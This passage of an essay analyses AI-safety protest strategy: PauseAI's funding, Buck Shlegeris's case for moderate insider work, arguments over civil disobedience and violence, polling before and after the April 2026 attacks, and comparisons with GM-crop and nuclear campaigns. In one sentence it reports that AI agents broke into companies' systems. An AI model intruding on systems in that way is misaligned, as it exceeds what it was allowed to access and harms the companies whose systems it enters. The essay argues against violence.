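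PauseAI's leaders start from the problem that a politician can agree with them and still do nothing. They compare her to a fund manager, whose clients forgive her for losing money when everyone else does but leave if she loses it alone. A politician who takes a position on AI early runs a similar risk if she turns out to be wrong, and visible support from many voters makes the position feel safer. Wiblin adds that politicians particularly fear blame for a disaster they had been warned about. That seems right, and it means a movement could matter even if it never wins a vote before a disaster happens.

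They also think a movement has to exist before it is needed, because people tend to join through friends, and those friendships take time to form. Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi, compared applicants who went with applicants who withdrew. The two groups differed more in their ties to other participants than in the strength of their convictions. A group that starts recruiting on the day of an AI disaster will have very few organisers, even if many people join its mailing list.

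To address the worry about takeover, PauseAI licenses its name and principles to its national groups, and the central body can withdraw that licence. Its leaders list association with violence as one way the movement could fail, and describe it as "catastrophic" unless the group acts quickly. The licence is a sensible precaution, but it only restrains people who want to keep using the name.

PauseAI's plans require much more money than it takes in. It estimated that survival would cost $300,000 a year, its growth plan about $1 million, and a version with paid advertising campaigns about $3.5 million. It still held its November march, a month after its money was due to run out, but a good turnout doesn't show that it can pay salaries next spring. Gates argues that grassroots groups need money within weeks rather than months, and that groups short of money learn to avoid ambitious plans. If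 funders took Leicht's advice, PauseAI would therefore come close to shutting down.

Safety groups can also build public support through online video instead of marches. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million. This approach carries little risk of a radical flank because viewers aren't gathered at a site they could blockade, but they may soon forget the subject. Groups can also spend money on elections. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), political committees that favour AI safety were a major funding force by October 2026, while the industry's best-known committee had reported no new donations for a quarter. A movement and a campaign fund probably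 work better together, since candidates want both money and voters.

### Shlegeris's case for working as a moderate

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) focuses more on how moderate and radical work affect a person's thinking than on reputation. He uses these terms differently from most research on protest. His "moderates" seek cheap safety measures at AI companies, and his "radicals" want costly restrictions, so the law-abiding PauseAI counts as radical.

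Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff who know more than he does about how their employers work and who notice if he bluffs. He often changes his mind after talking to them, and he can say harsh things in private without worrying about how a stranger will read them. Campaigners mostly talk to politicians and members of the public who know little about AI and need something to catch their attention, so they have little reason to look for flaws in arguments that already go over well. Shlegeris thinks this difference in audience has a large effect, but he explicitly says it doesn't show that the moderates' strategy is right.

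Several readers replied to this argument that people find it hard to think badly of their friends. Shlegeris had already conceded that moderates can become too friendly with the companies. One reader added that company staff correct an outsider according to their own view of reality, so he may gradually adopt their blind spots along with their facts. Another compared him to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Questions about cheap safety measures may be easier to think about clearly because they matter less.

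Yudkowsky replied that moderates choose beliefs that sound reasonable. He cited a 2020 forecast that put human-level AI around 2050, and a later estimate that the risk of catastrophe was about 5 per cent. Others objected that the forecast had very wide error bars and that he had misdescribed the risk estimate, and he accepted the factual correction. His broader complaint still has some force, since an estimate can be popular because it is comfortable. The best response came from another reader, who said that a person can hold alarming beliefs and still choose moderate methods. Shlegeris, for example, describes AI companies in the same post as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

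Moderates are also less candid in public, because they want to protect the relationships that give them access. Shlegeris agreed that this is a problem, though more for the field as a whole than for him, since he can be blunt in private. A legislator who hears only the polite version may conclude that the experts aren't very worried. Campaigners have more trouble getting access. A PauseAI volunteer said that the group's campaign over Google DeepMind's testing commitments had depended on the kind of detail Shlegeris values, but admitted that activists struggle to get real conversations with company staff.

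When a reader asked what his approach had achieved, Shlegeris pointed to companies' plans to adopt "AI control", safeguards meant to work even if an AI system is untrustworthy. Another reader wondered whether the companies would have made these plans anyway. Similarly, when protesters take credit for a law, it might have passed without them.

### Civil disobedience and violence

Supporters of civil disobedience think lawful protest is too easy to ignore. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that a company feels no pressure from a one-day protest, so protesters have to come every day and be "actually annoying". A hunger strike is legal, but the same reasoning could also justify blocking an entrance. Reichstadter, who went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic, made the argument in moral terms. In a statement quoted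 by UnHerd (2026), he accused "corrupt and inept governments" of protecting companies that endanger everyone. If he is right about the danger and the governments, it makes little sense to wait for a law.

Willingness to go to jail also shows that a person is serious in a way that signing a petition about extinction does not. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactics, and the group said its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Insulation was an unusually easy demand for a government to meet, though, because it lowers heating bills and doesn't threaten any powerful company with ruin.

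Fear of extinction from AI is a reason to oppose violence, although some people, usually critics, say that anyone who really feared it would be bombing AI companies. Violence would discredit the movement and invite a crackdown. It could also lead officials to treat AI as a matter of national security and handle it in secret, which would make public oversight and international agreement harder. If violence lowers the chance of a treaty, the harm it does grows with the size of the danger, so someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has more reason to oppose violence than someone who thinks the risk is tiny.

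Both PauseAI and Stop AI include property damage in their definition of violence. Arson can kill people whom the arsonist never saw, and vandalism may turn into a fight if an owner defends the building. Some activists would call the definition too strict because breaking a window doesn't injure anyone, but advocates gain little from winning an argument over definitions after the public has decided that a fire is violent.

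### Which disagreements are about facts

Better evidence about politicians, voters and companies could settle some of these disputes. Others depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come, so people who agree on that evidence could still choose different tactics.

| Dispute | Mainly about | What could change minds |
|---|---|---|
| Do legislators dismiss voters whom a funded group has organised? | Facts | Experiments with legislative staff |
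| Do company insiders win safety measures that would not have happened anyway? | Facts | Comparing companies with and without outside advisers |
| Will other causes take over a broad movement? | Facts | Whether joint campaigns keep extinction among their demands |
| Are cheap safety measures worth much if development continues? | Size of the risk | Evidence about how well the measures control advanced systems |
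| Is there time to persuade the public slowly? | Timing of the risk | Evidence about the speed of AI progress |

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks regulating AI too heavily would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too lightly, and that involving the public isn't very dangerous. Her first view is hard to reject if the chance of extinction is substantial, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would worry much more about losing new medicines. Her second view is a factual claim that Leicht could dispute even if he fully shared her fear of extinction.

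People who agree about everything except timing can still favour different tactics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that quiet lobbying has a 5 per cent chance of winning a strong law each year, while disruption has a 10 per cent chance in the first year but annoys enough people to cut the chance to 2.5 per cent in every later year.

| Years until it is too late | Chance with quiet lobbying | Chance with disruption |
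|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 44.4% |

On these assumptions, a person who expects disaster within three years should choose disruption and a person who expects it later should lobby, even though they agree about the effects of protest. But if disruption lowered the chance of a law from the start, no deadline would justify it, so people who expect disaster soon still need evidence that disruption works.

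Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with huge popular support and defeated an industry at the centre of the economy. That campaign took two decades to end Britain's slave trade and about three more to abolish slavery, which is longer than many of the people Miller wants to recruit expect to have.

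## How far findings from other movements apply to AI

Most of the protest experiments concern climate change or animals, and much of the evidence on violence comes from the United States in the 1960s. AI differs from those causes in several ways, most of which should make radicals less useful to moderate groups than the older research suggests. The polls and laws of 2026 provide a rough check, but too much else happened that year for them to be conclusive.

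### A public that is already worried

Climate activists often say they block roads to wake people up, but most Americans are already concerned about AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys based on random samples and found more negative than positive views in all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one pollster's wording. He also cites a September poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. It takes little to be "somewhat concerned" about something that could happen, but 38 per cent were very concerned.

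The largest recorded rise in public concern about AI came before Stop AI began in 2024, so blockades can't explain it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a much more likely cause.

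When this many people already agree with a movement, it has fewer left to persuade and more it could lose. Suppose an event puts off 5 per cent of those who already agree and persuades 5 per cent of those who don't (both figures are invented). If 30 people in 100 agreed beforehand, the movement loses 1.5 people and gains 3.5. If 64 agreed, it loses 3.2 and gains 1.8.

However, in Vandeweerdt's climate experiments, news of disruption moved the issue up people's list of problems without making them more concerned about it. AI also has plenty of room to move up that list. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The institute is a campaign group, and that condition makes a pause easy to support. Even so, PauseAI probably needs people who would change their vote over the issue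 more than it needs people who agree with it, and disruption might help it gain such voters.

All of this applies mainly to the West. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), mentions high levels of worry in Western countries. Elsewhere, people could learn something new from a protest, but fewer would sympathise with it to start with.

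### Support from both parties

Unlike American climate protesters, AI safety advocates have many Republican supporters they could offend. In the September poll, 54 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats said AI was developing too fast. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, since 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

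That balance is shifting. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, but by 2025 the parties were level at 50 and 51 per cent, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In June 2026, 49 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats were mainly concerned. The gap is wider on stronger statements. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that in September, 53 per cent of Democrats but 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

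A Republican president opposes slowing AI and voters often follow their party's leaders, which is enough to explain this without protest. But protests that look left-wing could speed it up. The people who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington building came from a climate group and an anti-OpenAI campaign, and a conservative who worries about AI might reasonably decide that he has little in common with them. A radical flank of farmers or churchgoers would carry less of this risk. In the Dutch experiment, people tolerated disruption by farmers more than the same disruption by climate activists, which suggests that the difference could be substantial.

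AI regulation still has bipartisan support that could be lost. In spring 2026, pollsters asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). That gap is still large, but the question mostly measures what people think of Trump. Asked directly about regulation in the same survey, majorities in both parties said the government had done too little.

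### Private access and national strategy

An opinion experiment can show whether the average voter likes ControlAI slightly better after reading about a blockade, but not whether a senator's assistant will still schedule a meeting with the group. Many moderate groups depend on a few dozen such assistants and on company staff who answer their emails.

Officials who work on AI can tell the groups apart better than most voters can, so radical acts should be more likely to make moderate groups look reasonable by contrast than to discredit them by association. But officials can also easily avoid any risk by refusing to meet. An aide who cancels a meeting after a firebombing loses almost nothing, while a photograph of her boss with the wrong person could mean a week of awkward questions. Violence should therefore damage access more than it damages average opinion, especially for groups the office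 has never dealt with. A blockade probably matters much less, and might even help a group whose proposal gives the official something to agree to.

Governments also have a strategic reason to want AI, which they did not have for segregation or battery cages. Rivalry with the Soviet Union gave Washington a reason to make concessions to the civil rights movement, and in 1952 the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that segregation was hurting the country's foreign relations. Washington's rivalry with China is instead a reason to refuse concessions to the AI safety movement. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI for fear that China would gain an advantage.

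The public cares less about the race with China. About eight in ten adults told the same pollsters that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, but slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Disruptive protest could therefore change voters' minds without changing the federal government's position. It is also more likely to bring harsh punishment than a protest over something the government can easily do without. State and local governments have less reason to think about China when they decide whether to allow a data center.

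### One name for many grievances

Most climate protesters want lower emissions, even if they disagree about tactics. People who protest against AI may want different things, such as less water use, more jobs for illustrators or the prevention of human extinction. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes posters with killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water consumption. It also mentions activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals who wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montréal. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, himself warns about extinction, so the vandals apparently either saw no difference between him and the AI companies or didn't care.

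This variety should weaken both the benefits and the harm that AI safety groups get from radicals. Someone who hears about the balloons in Amsterdam may not connect them with a treaty on superintelligence. If they do, it will probably be because both are called "anti-AI", and that connection can only hurt the safety groups. Any gain in attention is likely to go to whoever has the most concrete complaint, usually the residents.

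Luccioni and LaCroix argue that public alarm about "AI" as a single, autonomous force helps AI companies because it advertises how powerful their products are. That may be true of investors, but it is less convincing for voters, since people who think a product is dangerous tend to want it regulated.

### Crops and reactors

Campaigns against two earlier technologies are useful comparisons because both opposed an industry rather than a social injustice. In Britain, activists pulled up trial plots of genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and in 2000 a jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage to a field of maize. By then, several supermarket chains had removed modified ingredients from their own-brand food, and the European Union had stopped approving new modified crops, a freeze that lasted until 2004.

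The activists had two advantages that AI protesters lack. Supermarkets could switch to ordinary soya quite cheaply, and shoppers would miss nothing about the modified kind. Shoppers had also just lived through mad cow disease, after ministers had assured them that beef was safe. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that about four in five American adults surveyed in the summer had used AI in the previous month. They may distrust it, but many would notice if it disappeared. In the United States, where farmers adopted modified crops quickly and the public objected less, those crops now cover most of the land planted with maize and soya.

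Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI because governments considered it strategic. France built reactors to reduce its dependence on imported oil. A protester died in clashes with police at the Superphénix reactor site in 1977, and in 1982 an attacker fired rockets at the unfinished building. France completed the reactor anyway, but closed it in the late 1990s, after the Greens had joined the government. By then it had also proved expensive and unreliable. In West Germany, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the authorities eventually abandoned the reactor.

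American protesters also had mixed results. Police arrested more than 1,400 people at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977, but one of the two planned reactors still opened there in 1990. Orders for new American reactors had already collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, largely because of rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand. Protests caused delays that raised costs, so they may have contributed to the collapse. But a company struggling to pay for a reactor is much easier to stop than an AI company that investors are competing to fund.

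These histories suggest that radical action works best against a single site or a product that buyers can replace. That is encouraging for opponents of data centers but discouraging for people who want to halt frontier AI everywhere.

### Why the pause letter achieved little

The 43 AI disputes collected by Pi and colleagues support the same conclusion. Four of the disputes ended within a year. In one, British students protested in 2020 against an algorithm that had marked down their exam results, and the government withdrew the algorithm. The harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and teachers' grades could replace the algorithm's.

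The open letter of March 2023 was famous and had impressive signatories, but it had none of these advantages. Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one respect can't make up for weakness in another, so a large coalition can't replace a feasible alternative or a body with the power to enforce a decision. If they are right, blockades would do little to help pause campaigners, because they would mainly add to the publicity the campaigners already had.

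When a black student was arrested for sitting at a whites-only lunch counter, the cameras captured the injustice the civil rights movement was protesting. If someone is arrested for chaining OpenAI's door shut, the public sees that she is serious but doesn't see the harm she is trying to prevent. An arrest should therefore win less sympathy for AI protesters than it did for civil rights protesters, at least until AI causes a disaster that people can see.

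Pi and colleagues suggest that challengers who still have little evidence should first gather more, for example by coordinating requests for government records, though they did not compare radical tactics with moderate ones. Their advice is sensible for a dispute over an exam algorithm, but someone who expects a catastrophe within three years may find it too slow.

### Opinion before and after April 2026

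If the shooting in Indianapolis and the firebombing of Sam Altman's home had turned Americans against limits on AI, polls taken later in the year should show some sign of it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 per cent held this view in February, and the share in the September poll was similar, at 64 per cent. These figures are hard to compare directly because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in September picked one of the three speeds. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 75 per cent in February and 65 per cent in September.

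That doesn't establish a fall either, as two YouGov polls illustrate. In May, a month after the attacks, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of respondents said AI was moving too fast. By late July, the figure was 63 per cent. But the May answers add up to 100 per cent and the July answers to only 89, presumably because the other 11 per cent were unsure. Without them, the July figure is also 71 per cent.

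The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked mostly the same people the same questions before and after the attacks. It interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The table shows its results alongside two longer series. The last row comes from an annual survey that Gallup (2026) and Bentley University conducted in May.

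| Americans who say that | Before the attacks | After the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% | 68% |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% | 39% |
| They oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% | 61% |
| They are more concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park) | 50% in 2025 | 52% |
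| AI does more harm than good, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) | 36% in 2025 | 47% |

The changes in the first two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The data on support for regulation are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so a collapse in support after the attacks is very unlikely. Opposition to local data centers did rise by about 12 points, with increases among both Republicans (39 to 54 per cent) and Democrats (57 to 69 per cent).

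Opposition grew most on data centers, the issue the Indianapolis gunman cared about. Someone could cite this to defend the shooting, but the evidence that the shooting caused the growth is no better than the evidence that electricity bills did. Candidates were also arguing about data centers in the midterm campaigns, and local groups had been fighting them for more than a year.

Young people's views of AI also began to worsen before the attacks. Nolan cites a Gallup poll, published in the week of the firebombing, in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 per cent in a year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already reported in March that views of AI were worsening.

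### Why the sequence can't show what the attacks did

A great deal happened between the two Annenberg surveys. In the week of the firebombing, Anthropic launched Mythos, a model it said was too dangerous to release to the public. People were also hearing about layoffs that executives blamed on AI, and the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent by June. Later in the summer, people learned that AI agents had broken into companies' systems, and this news would affect any comparison that ends in September.

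These events could hide a backlash. Suppose that new models and job losses raised support for regulation by 6 points and the attacks lowered it by 3.5. Support would then rise by 2.5 points, as it did in the survey. The result would be the same if the attacks raised support by 2.5 points and the other events had no effect. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparable group of Americans who heard about the new models and job losses but not about the attacks.

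The polls also didn't measure whether people trusted PauseAI, would join it or would want their representative to meet it, though these attitudes matter most to moderate groups. A firebombing could ruin the organisations campaigning for regulation without changing public support for regulation.

The same problem arises with legislation. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). So the attacks three months earlier did not make a strict safety law impossible. But California and New York had both passed laws on the largest developers in 2025, and Illinois may simply have been following them. Its legislature normally finishes its spring session in May, so the bill was probably well under way before the firebombing.

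The data center laws in Oklahoma and the moratorium in New York also came after April. Their dates don't show whether either state would have acted sooner or more boldly if the attacks had not happened.

### How to test it directly

An experiment on AI protest would be more informative than another comparison of dates. Researchers could show Americans a news story about a lawful march, a blockade of an AI company's office or an arson attack on one, and show a control group an unrelated story. Half of all participants would then read about a moderate group that wants published safety audits, and the other half about a moderate group that wants a pause, because the climate results suggest that sharing a demand with radicals may hurt a moderate group.

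Some participants should read about the moderate group in a separate article a week or two later, with no explanation of how it differs from the radicals. Researchers should measure whether participants support the group and its policy, how much priority they give to AI, and whether they will donate part of a bonus payment or sign up for a mailing list.

Testing whether a story affects Democrats and Republicans differently takes a larger study than measuring its average effect. If the difference were as small as the average effect Simpson and colleagues found, detecting it would take about 3,200 people per story instead of 800, assuming equal numbers from each party.

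Testing whether an attack affects access to officials requires a different study. Researchers could give legislative staff a news summary that does or doesn't mention an attack, then show them a meeting request from a safety group and ask whether they would accept. Congress is too small for this to work well. Even if all 535 offices took part, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 12 percentage points in acceptance. State legislatures would suit the study better because they have more than 7,000 members in total and are passing most of the AI laws. Staff may say they would accept a meeting that they would decline in practice, so researchers should compare the answers with meeting records where those are public.
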